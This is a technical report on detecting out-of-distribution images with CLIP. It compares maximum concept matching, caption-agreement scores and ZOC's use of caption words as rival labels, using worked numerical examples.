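# Detecting out-of-distribution images by comparing captions with known class names

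## Background: how an image classifier can tell that an input is unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of spotting inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier can output. Suppose a classifier has three classes, "cat", "dog" and "horse", and receives a photograph of an alpaca. It can only return one of the three, probably "horse", and any software that relies on it will record the wrong animal. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous driving and medical diagnosis among the settings where this kind of error is dangerous. A detector working alongside the classifier computes a score for each image, and the system withholds the label when the score is too low.

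Some detectors use language to compute their score. Given a photograph of an alpaca, a captioner (a model that describes images) might produce "an alpaca standing in a field". A program can then measure how well that sentence fits the known class name "horse", a quantity called caption agreement. These detectors build on, and compete with, a simpler method that needs no caption.

### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

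An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes that the system should recognise, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of them. A photograph of a dog is ID for the three-class system and the alpaca is OOD. This doesn't depend on which images the underlying model was trained on. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) stresses that for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, OOD means matching none of the class names that the user supplied. CLIP's training data very likely included plenty of alpacas, but the alpaca is still OOD because "alpaca" isn't one of those class names.

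Some OOD images are much harder to detect than others. The alpaca is near-OOD because the picture, with a four-legged animal in a field, looks much like the pictures of horses. A photograph of a house number would be far-OOD. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) applies the same distinction to standard datasets. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes such as fish, flowers and trees, street-view house numbers are far-OOD, while CIFAR-10, with classes such as cat, frog and truck, is near-OOD. There is no firm boundary between the two. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) separates near from far by image content for the CIFAR datasets. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so the suite sorts its OOD collections by how badly existing detectors do on them,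 which means that "near-OOD" there is partly a label for images that are hard to detect.

Blur, compression or odd lighting changes how images of known classes look, but not the classes themselves. This is called covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which they count as ID because a classifier should still label it "dog". *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, does the same, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, counts covariate shift as OOD too. Below, OOD always has the narrower sense, which excludes covariate shift. The distinction matters in practice because a detector that reacts to anything odd-looking will reject blurry dogs along with alpacas. When Zhang and colleagues added covariate-shifted images to the ID side of their tests, all the approaches they tried performed poorly.

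### How CLIP compares a photograph with a class name

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM), meaning a model that handles images and text together. Miyai and colleagues found that work on language-based OOD detection rarely uses any other VLM. CLIP has two separate parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which in one common version is a list of 512 numbers, and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions and adjusts both encoders to make the vectors of the $N$ true pairs point in more similar directions and those of the $N^2-N$ wrong pairings point in less similar ones.

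The measure of "similar directions" is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and passes it through the text encoder. The image then gets the class whose prompt has the highest cosine with it, the nearest class name. No training on labelled cats, dogs or horses is necessary, which is why the literature calls this zero-shot classification.

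Cosines are not probabilities. The usual way to turn them into something that adds up to one is the softmax. If $s_i$ is the cosine between the image and class $i$, and there are $K$ classes, then

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. A small $\tau$ magnifies small differences between cosines until one class gets nearly all the probability, and a large $\tau$ makes the class probabilities more even. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training. According to Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, it starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01, which is so small that one class tends to get nearly all the probability.

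### Maximum concept matching

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities as the detection score. They named it maximum concept matching, or MCM:

$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}.$$

Ming and colleagues use a default temperature of 1, a hundred times CLIP's. In one of their experiments, with 100 classes, they put the cut-off for the highest cosine at about 0.26. The cosines in the following example are invented but of a realistic size.

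| Image | cat | dog | horse | MCM ($\tau=1$) | Top probability at $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.352 | 99.95% |
| Alpaca | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.343 | 97.6% |
| Pencil scrawl | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.352 | 99.95% |

For the alpaca, the three exponentials at temperature 1 are 1.221, 1.234 and 1.284, which sum to 3.739. Its score is 1.284 divided by 3.739, or 0.343. The horse's score is 0.352. Both are just above one third, the lowest possible score with three classes, and this is normal for MCM. With 100 classes the lowest possible score is 0.010, and Ming and colleagues' cut-off was about 0.011. Only the order of the scores matters, and the horse scores higher than the alpaca.

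A user who read the softmax probabilities in the right-hand column as confidence would conclude that the alpaca has a 97.6% chance of being a horse. But these probabilities must add up to one over cat, dog and horse, so they only show how the three classes compare with one another. At CLIP's temperature, a lead of 0.04 in cosine similarity is enough to give one class nearly all the probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) described the same problem before CLIP existed, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attributed this to the softmax's exponential, which turns small differences in a network's raw outputs into large differences in probability. The top probability was still somewhat useful as a score, because real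 digits tended to get an even higher one.

A higher temperature softens the numbers but does not cure the underlying trouble, as the pencil scrawl shows. It matches every class name worse than the alpaca does. Yet each of its cosines is exactly 0.07 below the horse's, and a constant shift cancels out of the softmax, so it gets the horse's score to the last decimal. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, prove this in general. When the temperature is large compared with the spread of the cosines,

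$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}\approx\frac1K+\frac{1}{K\tau}\Big(\max_i s_i-\operatorname{mean}_i s_i\Big).$$

So MCM measures how far the best class stands out from the average class (sharpness) and discards how well the image matches the classes in absolute terms (level). For the alpaca, the formula gives 1/3 + 0.03/3, which is again 0.343.

The softmax discards the overall level of the cosines and keeps only the differences between them. Ming and colleagues justify this by arguing that an OOD image tends to have nearly equal cosines with all the known classes, whereas an ID image has one that is clearly higher. Under an assumption of that kind, they prove that above a certain temperature the softmax accepts no more OOD images than the maximum cosine alone would. They estimate that temperature at about 0.65 in their 100-class experiment, which is below their default of 1 but above CLIP's 0.01. The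 assumption seems reasonable for a house number but less so for an alpaca, which looks more like a horse than like a cat.

### Measuring a detector

A detector needs a threshold, and practitioners usually set it using only ID images because they don't know in advance which unfamiliar things will appear. Suppose the three-class system processes 20 ID images and 5 OOD images. Seventeen of the ID images score above 0.350, and the other three score 0.346, 0.342 and 0.336. The OOD images score 0.348, 0.343 (the alpaca), 0.340, 0.338 and 0.335.

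The threshold must drop to 0.342 for the detector to accept 95% of the ID photographs (19 of 20). At that threshold, it also accepts two of the five OOD images, including the alpaca. A detector's FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Here the FPR95 is 40%, and lower is better.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 possible pairs. The seventeen highest-scoring ID photographs each outscore all five OOD inputs, which accounts for 85 pairs, and the other three outscore 4, 3 and 1. The ID photograph therefore scores higher in 93 of the 100 pairs, for an AUROC of 93%. The same detector accepts two of the five OOD inputs, which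 the high AUROC can obscure. Published results often show this pattern, so it helps to read the AUROC alongside the share of OOD inputs accepted.

In this report, a higher score means a more ID-like image, but some papers reverse this convention. Zhang and colleagues define a score that rises with "OOD-ness" and treat OOD as the positive class. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) refers to an "anomaly or uncertainty score" but classifies an image as ID when that score is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that flipping both the sign of the score and the positive class leaves AUROC unchanged. FPR95 can change, because with OOD as the positive class it becomes the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags while catching 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, catching 95% of the five OOD images means catching all five, which also flags three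 of the 20 ID photographs, so the same 25 scores now give an FPR95 of 15%.

These measures show how much harder near OOD images are to detect than far ones. In 2021, the best published AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from house numbers (far OOD) was close to 99%, while for distinguishing them from CIFAR-10 images (near OOD) it was around 85%. Fort and colleagues raised the near-OOD figure to 96% with a large pre-trained network. They also sorted CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images by eye and got the same AUROC.

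MCM performs much worse when the list of known classes is longer. Ming and colleagues tested it on the same four collections of OOD images (plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures) while varying the known classes. The average FPR95 was 0.33% with ten ImageNet classes, 32.58% with 100, and 42.74% with all 1,000, where the AUROC was 90.77%. Dropping the softmax and scoring by the maximum cosine alone raised the 1,000-class FPR95 to 69.08%.

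The advantage of sharpness over level in that last comparison depends on the dataset. On CUB-200, a set of 200 bird species, De la Jara and colleagues got an FPR95 of 23% from MCM and 2% from the plain maximum. On satellite tiles and line drawings, MCM came close to chance because even the ID images match no class name sharply. They compared seven detectors on seventeen ID datasets, and each detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. A good ImageNet result for MCM, or for a new detector that beats MCM only there, is therefore weak evidence of how the method will do on other kinds of images, such as sketches.

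### What a captioner does differently

MCM works entirely from the list of class names. Given a picture of an alpaca, CLIP would probably rank "a photo of an alpaca" first, but only if someone had included that text among the options. A captioner needs no list. It generates a sentence word by word, so it can produce "alpaca" even if nobody anticipated one. CLIP and captioners are also trained for different tasks. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP to match captions to images, which never requires it to produce a word. GPT-4V and LLaVA, which Miyai and colleagues discuss as the next generation of vision-language models, do write text and can serve as captioners.

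Ming and colleagues considered it an advantage that MCM needs no captioner. They argued that poor captions lead to poor detection and that running a reliable caption generator on every image adds considerable computation. Their comparison used a text decoder attached to CLIP's image encoder. Current models write much better descriptions, so the objection about caption quality is probably weaker now, but the objection about computation still applies to any method that writes a new caption for each image.

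Comparing a caption with a class name compares text with text, whereas MCM compares an image with text. In CLIP, these two kinds of comparison run on different scales because of the modality gap, which Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first described in *Mind the Gap*. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space, so even a photograph and its own caption are some way apart. Two captions picked at random from their sample had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, about twice the 0.26 that was enough to count as a match between an image and a class name in Ming and colleagues' experiment.

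## The basic test: does the caption agree with the nearest class name?

A caption-based detector measures how similar a class name from CLIP is to a sentence from a captioner. The system that knows only "cat", "dog" and "horse" processes each image in four steps.

1. CLIP compares the image with "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a horse" and returns the nearest class name.
2. A captioner describes the same image. Its instructions do not contain the class list.
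3. CLIP's text encoder turns the caption into one vector and the prompt for the nearest class into another.
4. The program computes the cosine of the two vectors and withholds the label if the cosine is below a threshold.

Step 2 leaves out the class list because including it would bring back the forced choice. Asked "Is this a cat, a dog or a horse?", a captioner will probably pick one of the three and label the alpaca a horse again. With an open instruction such as "Describe this image in one sentence", it can write "alpaca". The threshold in step 4 comes from ID images, as in MCM.

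### Two versions of the score

Let $f(x)$ be CLIP's vector for image $x$, $g$ its text encoder, $t_1,\dots,t_K$ the class prompts and $c(x)$ the caption. The nearest class is

$$k^*=\arg\max_k \cos\big(f(x),g(t_k)\big),$$

and the score from the four steps is the caption's agreement with that class:

$$A_{\text{chosen}}(x)=\cos\big(g(c(x)),\,g(t_{k^*})\big).$$

Another version compares the caption with every known class and keeps the highest cosine:

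$$A_{\max}(x)=\max_k \cos\big(g(c(x)),\,g(t_k)\big).$$

*SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026), a system that chooses among several OOD detectors, defines caption agreement as this maximum. It uses the raw cosine instead of a softmax probability, so it keeps the overall level of similarity that MCM discards.

The chosen-class score and the maximum are equal when the caption best matches the class that CLIP chose for the image. Otherwise the maximum is higher. Suppose CLIP mistakes a dog for a cat and the captioner writes "a dog asleep on a sofa". The chosen-class score compares that caption with "a photo of a cat" and is low, so the system withholds the label. The maximum comes from the match with "a photo of a dog" and is high, so the system accepts the image and labels it a cat. For OOD detection alone, withholding the label is the error, because a dog is ID. Someone who prefers no label to a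 wrong one might still want the system to withhold it.

The maximum is riskier with OOD images. If the captioner writes "an alpaca and a sheepdog in a field", the caption is fairly close to "a photo of a dog", so the system may accept the picture even though it labels it "horse". A longer class list makes such accidental matches more likely. The chosen-class score is less vulnerable to them, but a long list hurts it too. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include "llama", which CLIP would probably choose for an alpaca, and a caption about an alpaca is presumably closer to "llama" than to "horse".

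### An alpaca, a horse and a pony

The cosines in the following table are invented. The threshold is 0.76.

| Image | Caption | Image with "horse" | Caption with "cat" | Caption with "dog" | Caption with "horse" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | "a horse standing in a field" | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.84 | accept |
| Small horse | "a pony standing in a field" | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.74 | withhold |
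| Alpaca | "an alpaca standing in a field" | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 | withhold |

CLIP chooses "horse" for all three images, and "horse" is also the best match for all three captions, so both versions of the score agree. The detector correctly accepts the first horse and rejects the alpaca, but it wrongly rejects the second horse, even though the label and caption were both right.

Lowering the threshold to 0.73 would make the system accept the pony photograph. But a photograph of a mule, which is OOD for this system, might get a caption that scores 0.75 with "horse", and the system would then accept it too. Some of the difference between "pony" and "horse" is only in wording, and cosine similarity can't distinguish that from a difference in the animal.

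The captioner could also mistake the alpaca for a horse and write "a horse standing in a field". The alpaca would then get the same score as the real horse, 0.84. Caption agreement depends only on the caption and the chosen class, so no threshold could tell these two pictures apart.

### When the two signals disagree

A detector that uses both caption agreement and the image's similarity to its nearest class needs a separate cut-off between high and low for each. The table uses the chosen-class version of caption agreement.

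| Image–class similarity | Caption agreement | Most likely cause | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | An ID image with the right label | An OOD image that CLIP and the captioner both mistake for the same class |
| High | Low | A near-OOD image, such as the alpaca | An ID image whose caption uses another word or describes the background |
| Low | High | An ID image with an unusual look, such as a blurry dog | An OOD image in which a known object plays a minor part |
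| Low | Low | A far-OOD image, such as a house number | An ID image too degraded for either model |

The alpaca's row is the main reason to try captions. Its image score is close to a horse's, so only the word "alpaca" in the caption indicates that the object is unfamiliar. The pony, which is a kind of horse, is in the same row, so the detector cannot treat every such disagreement as proof of an unfamiliar object.

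Caption agreement could also help with covariate shift, such as blur, provided that the captioner handles the blur better than CLIP does. Blurring a photo of a dog can lower its similarity to every class name, and a detector based on that similarity may reject it. If the captioner still writes "a blurry photo of a dog", the caption remains close to "a photo of a dog".

### Can a caption add information?

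The captioner computes its sentence from the image, so the sentence cannot reveal anything about the image that the pixels do not already contain. Information theory has a formal version of this objection, the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ record whether an image is ID or OOD, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the caption $c$ depends on $Y$ only through the image $x$, then

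$$I(Y;c)\le I(Y;x).$$

This is true, but it compares the caption with the whole image, which MCM-type detectors don't use. MCM reduces the image to $K$ cosines (three in the running example) and then to a single score. The relevant quantity is $I(Y;c\mid s)$, the information the caption adds about $Y$ once the list of cosines $s$ is known, and it can be well above zero. For example, a horse and an alpaca can have nearly the same cosines with "cat", "dog" and "horse", but the captioner can describe them differently because it isn't limited to those three words.

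The caption test helps less when the captioner and the classifier share an image encoder. If that encoder gives alpacas almost the same vectors as horses, CLIP will return "horse" for an alpaca and the captioner will probably write "horse" too. Suppose that, out of 100 alpacas, 40 pass CLIP's image-score test and the captioner writes "horse" for 20. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, about 8 alpacas pass both tests. If CLIP also accepts all 20 of the miscaptioned images, 20 pass both.

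How much the captioner and the classifier share depends on what the captioner receives. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces ZOC, a detector built around caption words. Its text decoder works from the encoder's summary of the whole image, so the caption also lacks any details missing from that summary. Other captioners read a separate vector for each patch of the image, so they can recover details that the classifier's single vector has lost, even when the same encoder produces both the patch vectors and the single vector.

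A developer can measure the overlap. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced image consistency for this kind of purpose. Image consistency is the probability that a classifier trained on the captioner's own visual features gives to the objects in the caption. A high value means that the captioner's errors resemble the classifier's. The paper also measures whether errors follow from the preceding words, since a captioner that has written "a plate of food with broccoli and a" may well add "fork" based on those words alone. For OOD detection, the simplest check would be to take the OOD images that CLIP accepts and count how often the caption names the same wrong class as CLIP.

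### Evidence from classification

Classification experiments provide some evidence that captions contain extra information. *Image-Caption Encoding for Improving Zero-Shot Generalization* (Yu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses captions to correct class predictions. Its method, ICE, is based on the observation that when CLIP-style models predict the wrong class, the right one is usually among their top five predictions.

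ICE needs no training. It takes the few classes with the highest image probabilities, and a shortlist of about four worked best. A captioner then describes the image several times with different opening words, such as "a photo of" or "a photo containing", and ICE averages the caption vectors. Three captions were about optimal. Accuracy varied a lot from one opening to another, and averaging removed much of that variation. A softmax over the cosines between the averaged caption and the class prompts gives a second set of probabilities, and ICE picks the shortlisted class with the highest

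$$p^{\text{image}}_k+\lambda\,p^{\text{caption}}_k.$$

The weight $\lambda$ changes from image to image. With $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_C$ for the standard deviations of the shortlisted image and caption probabilities, and leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\lambda=\xi\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sqrt{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_C^2}},$$

where $\xi$ is a fixed number. A large standard deviation means that one class stands out. The caption therefore counts for more when it clearly favours one class and the image does not.

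Yu and colleagues ran ICE with three models that can write captions: CoCa, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten datasets, which range from pets and cars to textures and satellite images.

| Captioner | Image alone | One caption alone | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa | 74.8 | 61.6 | 75.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 72.0 | 48.0 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA | 72.0 | 38.8 | 71.9 |

The gains are small, and with LLaVA the average falls slightly. CoCa's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 61.3% on satellite images but fell from 97.6% to 97.1% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects. The paper's text gives the gap between caption and image accuracy as about 5%, but its results show a gap of 13 points for CoCa and far more for the other two models.

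On aircraft models, CoCa's caption alone reached 40.7% and its image vector alone reached 36.8%, although both came from the same image encoder. So sharing an encoder does not make captions redundant. Yu and colleagues suggest that the text decoder had learned to connect fine visual details with the names of aircraft. The other captioners did not show the same advantage. LLaVA's captions got 4.9% on the same aircraft.

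These accuracies also give a lower limit on how often a caption disagrees with a correct label. The image alone gives the right class for 75.1% of ImageNet pictures and CoCa's caption alone for 58.8%, so for at least 16.3% the image gives the right class and the caption a different one. For LLaVA's captions of pets, where the classes are breeds of cat and dog, the accuracies are 93.6% and 19.8%, so the share is at least 73.8%. A detector that required the same class from both would wrongly reject all of these ID pictures. A cosine threshold is less strict, but captions of ID images fail to point to the right class too often for such a failure to be strong evidence that an image is OOD.

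ICE tests classification, not OOD rejection. Yu and colleagues use "OOD" to mean new datasets and new styles of picture, but every test image belongs to one of the listed classes, and ICE always returns a class. It can succeed with captions that would be nearly useless for rejection. In one of their examples, "a photo of a black and white dog" moved the prediction from Appenzeller Sennenhund, a three-coloured breed, to the correct Border collie. The caption only had to favour one listed breed over another, and it would fit a black and white dog of an unlisted breed just as well.

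### What has to be normalised

Caption length is one of many factors that affect caption agreement regardless of whether an image is ID. *MSD-Score* (2026), a method for grading captions, assumes that short captions mostly go wrong by leaving things out and long ones by adding things the image does not support. Length also affects the comparison when the caption is accurate. CLIP's text encoder compresses a whole description into one vector, so a caption that mentions a horse, a fence, a hillside and the weather will tend to lie further from "a photo of a horse" than a five-word caption about the horse. If one captioner writes the captions used to set the threshold and a wordier one runs in deployment, the detector will reject more ID images. Keeping the captioning instruction and length limit fixed, and resetting the threshold if either changes, prevents this.

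Other objects in the picture cause a similar problem. Yu and colleagues describe an image whose correct class is "bed" and whose caption is "a picture of a teddy bear". The caption is accurate, but the dataset's label refers to a different object. Asking the captioner to name the main object helps only if it would pick the same one as the people who labelled the images. Asking it to list all visible objects makes the caption more likely to include the correct class name, but also makes the caption of an OOD image more likely to mention a known class.

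Captions and class names can also differ in wording. Synonyms are easy to handle because a system can store "car" and "automobile" as two names for one class and keep the higher similarity. Broader and narrower terms are harder. Every pony is a horse, so "pony" should count as full agreement with "horse". But "animal" fits the horse and the alpaca equally well, so it should count neither for nor against agreement. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a narrower term from a broader one. A dictionary that records which terms fall under which could replace "pony" with "horse" before the comparison and set "animal" aside as uninformative.

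Caption agreement needs its own threshold because text–text cosines run much higher than image–text ones. The two scales need not match because, as *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out, CLIP's training loss contains only similarities between images and texts. Two captions that both have a cosine of 0.26 with the same photograph may be identical or have vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, and the loss for that photograph is the same. The paper concludes that similarities within one modality are uncalibrated. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) re-examines the evidence for this claim, which is still debated. Much of that evidence comes from comparing images with other images, so it has little direct bearing on captions and class names.

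Using ranks avoids the question of scale. Wisell and Sekeh replace each detector's raw score with the fraction of ID calibration images that score lower, which puts all detectors on the same scale from 0 to 1. Ranking within each chosen class would also correct for differences between classes. For example, if captions of ID horses had an average similarity of 0.80 with "horse" and captions of ID cats averaged 0.74 with "cat", a single threshold would reject too many cats. Ranking by class requires enough ID images of each class, which a system that works from class names alone does not have.

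### Whole captions or only the nouns

The simplest way to remove the field, the fence and the weather is to extract the nouns and compare them with the class name one at a time. If $N(x)$ is the set of nouns in the caption, the score becomes

$$A_{\text{noun}}(x)=\max_{n\in N(x)}\cos\big(g(n),\,g(t_{k^*})\big).$$

For the alpaca, the program compares "alpaca" and "field" with "horse". The caption's length then matters much less, and it is easy to look up "pony" in a dictionary.

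An experiment on a related task suggests that short labels are a more useful signal than whole captions. *Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision* (2022) trained an object detector with CLIP text vectors and compared supervision from image labels with supervision from whole captions. On classes without box annotations, the detector scored 19.8 with image labels and 17.4 with whole captions on one benchmark, and 24.1 and 21.0 on another. Whole captions still helped. But the experiment used the text to train a detector to locate objects, so it is only indirect evidence about which text to compare at test time.

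Extracting only the nouns from a caption discards the words that describe each object's role. "A statue of a horse", "a child on a rocking horse" and "a man looking at a painting of a horse" all contain "horse", and a program that treats each word separately will extract "dog" from "hot dog". *CAPTION* (2020), a system that looks for wrong words in captions by comparing their nouns with the objects an object detector finds, has this problem. In one of its examples, a picture shows a man on a motorcycle with a woman and a bicycle behind him. The false caption "a man riding a bicycle" passes because the picture contains both a man and a bicycle.

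Encoding the whole sentence preserves at least some of this structure. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), CLIP treats a caption much like an unordered collection of words when comparing it with an image, but not when working with text alone. This favours whole captions when the class name appears in a misleading role, as with the statue. For plain photographs of single objects, nouns look like the better choice. A compromise is to ask the captioner for a short phrase that names the main object, which keeps "a statue of a horse" intact and leaves out the field.

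### How well does it detect OOD images?

Very few published experiments, if any, seem to measure caption agreement alone as an OOD score. The literature has mostly used captions in other ways. ZOC, which the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) presents as a representative CLIP-based method, compares caption words with the image rather than with the class names. *A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning* (Shalev, Shalev and Keshet, 2022) scores an image by the probability the captioner assigns to its own sentence, without using class names. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) computes the maximum agreement with any known class, but only as one of four parts of a combined score, and it subtracts that part, so high agreement counts as a sign of an OOD image.

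*SABRE* comes closest, but it gives no AUROC for caption agreement by itself. Its detectors with a caption term also measure distances between images differently from the baseline without one, so the caption's effect can't be isolated. Comparing two of its detectors, SMAP and MMCA, does isolate the effect of a related signal. Both add the caption's shortfall, $1-A_{\max}$, to a measure of how far the image lies from ID training images. The only difference is that MMCA adds a penalty when the caption's best-matching class is outside the group of classes nearest to the image. This penalty is similar to the chosen-class score because it checks whether the caption and the image point to the same group.

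The penalty did not help. Wisell and Sekeh tested both detectors with CLIP and similar encoders on everyday photographs and microscope images of tissue. MMCA had the lower AUROC in all 27 direct comparisons across the four general-purpose encoders, by 0.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

However, the conditions were unfavourable to captions. By default, the penalty sorts the known classes into only four groups and ignores any disagreement within a group. For the tissue images, the captioner was also told not to name or guess the tissue type, so that it wouldn't leak the answer. That left it to describe shapes, staining and texture, which gave the detector little to compare with a class name.

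## Using caption words as rival labels

A program can give CLIP the caption's words as extra labels for the image, instead of comparing the caption with a class name. If the captioner writes "an alpaca standing in a field", CLIP chooses among "cat", "dog", "horse", "alpaca" and "field". With only the three known classes, and at its own temperature, CLIP gave the alpaca a 97.6% probability of being a horse. If "alpaca" has a cosine of 0.30 with the photograph and "horse" has 0.25, adding "alpaca" as a label cuts the probability of "horse" to 0.7%.

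ZOC, which Esmaeilpour and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, uses caption words as rival labels. Fort and colleagues had already tried extra labels, but they supplied the true names of the OOD classes, which a system in use doesn't have. ZOC gets its extra labels from the image itself. It also avoids one difficulty of caption agreement, because CLIP compares the class names and the caption words with the same image, so all the cosines are on one scale.

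### Turning an image into a list of words

CLIP can't write, so Esmaeilpour and colleagues attached a text decoder to its image encoder. The decoder is BERT large, a language model with 24 layers, and it produces a caption one word at a time. At each step it receives the words so far and the single vector $z$ in which CLIP summarises the image. The training data came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. For a human caption $w_1,\dots,w_T$, training minimises

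$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1};z),$$

which rewards the decoder for giving each next word of the human caption a high probability. CLIP's two encoders stay as they were.

During training, the decoder always continues the human caption, but in use it has to continue its own, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the sentence. Some training methods reduce this problem, but Esmaeilpour and colleagues saw no need for them because ZOC requires relevant words, not a good sentence.

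ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words at every position in the caption, where an ordinary captioner would settle on one. It pools these words, and each distinct word becomes a candidate label. Esmaeilpour and colleagues chose 35 by looking at COCO validation images and then used it for every dataset. Meyer's reimplementation of ZOC, in the 2023 master's thesis *On the Potential and Limits of Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, allowed up to 77 positions, which gives up to 2,695 words before duplicates are removed.

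ZOC uses many candidate words because an irrelevant one does little harm. If the decoder proposes "giraffe" for a photograph of a boat, CLIP finds a low similarity between the two and gives the word almost no probability. But if none of the candidates fits the image, they can't compete with the known classes, and ZOC may miss that the image is out-of-distribution. The candidates don't have to include the right name. In the paper's illustration, the image shows a boat and the known classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog. The word "boat" is missing from the candidates, but ZOC still flags the image because other candidates fit it better than the six class names do.

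### The score

Let $\mathcal{Y}_s$ be the known labels and $\mathcal{Y}_u$ the caption words. ZOC puts every label from both sets into the prompt "This is a photo of a ...", and CLIP measures the cosine $s_y$ between the image and each prompt. A softmax at temperature 0.01, which multiplies every cosine by 100, turns these into probabilities:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{100\,s_y}}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}_s\cup\mathcal{Y}_u}e^{100\,s_{y'}}},\qquad S(x)=1-\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}_s}P(y\mid x).$$

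$S$ is the share of the probability that goes to the caption words, so a high $S$ means the image is OOD, whereas a high score in MCM or caption agreement means it is in-distribution. The system withholds the label when $S$ is above the threshold.

The cosines in this example are invented. For simplicity, each image has two caption words, and the known classes other than "dog" match the images too poorly to matter.

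| Image | Label | Origin | Cosine | $e^{100s}$ relative to "dog" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | dog | known class | 0.22 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Boat | ship | caption | 0.27 | 148.4 | 72.7% |
| Boat | harbor | caption | 0.26 | 54.6 | 26.8% |
| Dog | dog | known class | 0.27 | 1 | 62.0% |
| Dog | puppy | caption | 0.265 | 0.607 | 37.6% |
| Dog | grass | caption | 0.22 | 0.007 | 0.4% |

The boat's score is 0.727 + 0.268, or about 0.995, and the dog's is 0.376 + 0.004, or about 0.38. Any threshold between these scores separates the two images, but 0.38 is high for a clear photograph of a known class. Nearly all of it comes from "puppy", and without that word the dog's score would be 0.007.

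It helps to rewrite the score as odds. When a single known label with cosine $s^*$ dominates the others,

$$\frac{S}{1-S}\approx\sum_{u\in\mathcal{Y}_u}e^{100\,(s_u-s^*)}.$$

A caption word that fits the image as well as the best known label adds 1 to this sum. A word that trails by 0.01 adds 0.37, and one that trails by 0.05 adds only 0.007. "Grass" therefore barely affects the score, while "puppy", which trails by 0.005, adds 0.61 to the sum. If the decoder also produced "hound" with the same cosine as "puppy", the dog's score would rise to 0.55, even though the picture would be the same.

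Synonyms are a bigger problem for ZOC than for caption agreement. A caption containing "puppy" is still fairly close to "a photo of a dog" in text space, so caption agreement drops only a little. In ZOC, the better a synonym fits the picture, the more probability it takes from the correct class.

Exact repeats are easy to remove. Ming and colleagues describe a photograph of a bird in a tree, with the caption words "bird" and "tree". "Bird" is also a known class. If both copies of "bird" stay in the list, they share the probability equally and $S$ is about 0.5. Deleting the caption's copy brings $S$ close to 0. Meyer also removed the known labels from the candidates. But if the known class is "dog", a filter that looks for identical strings leaves "puppy" and "dogs" in the list.

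Words such as "the" and "with" also end up among the candidates. Esmaeilpour and colleagues argue that they don't affect the AUROC because they occur for every image, which is only roughly true. If "the" has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with every image, it adds 0.001 to the sum for the dog and 0.14 to the sum for the boat, because the boat matches its closest known label less well. The effect is small, and in this case it helps separate the two images.

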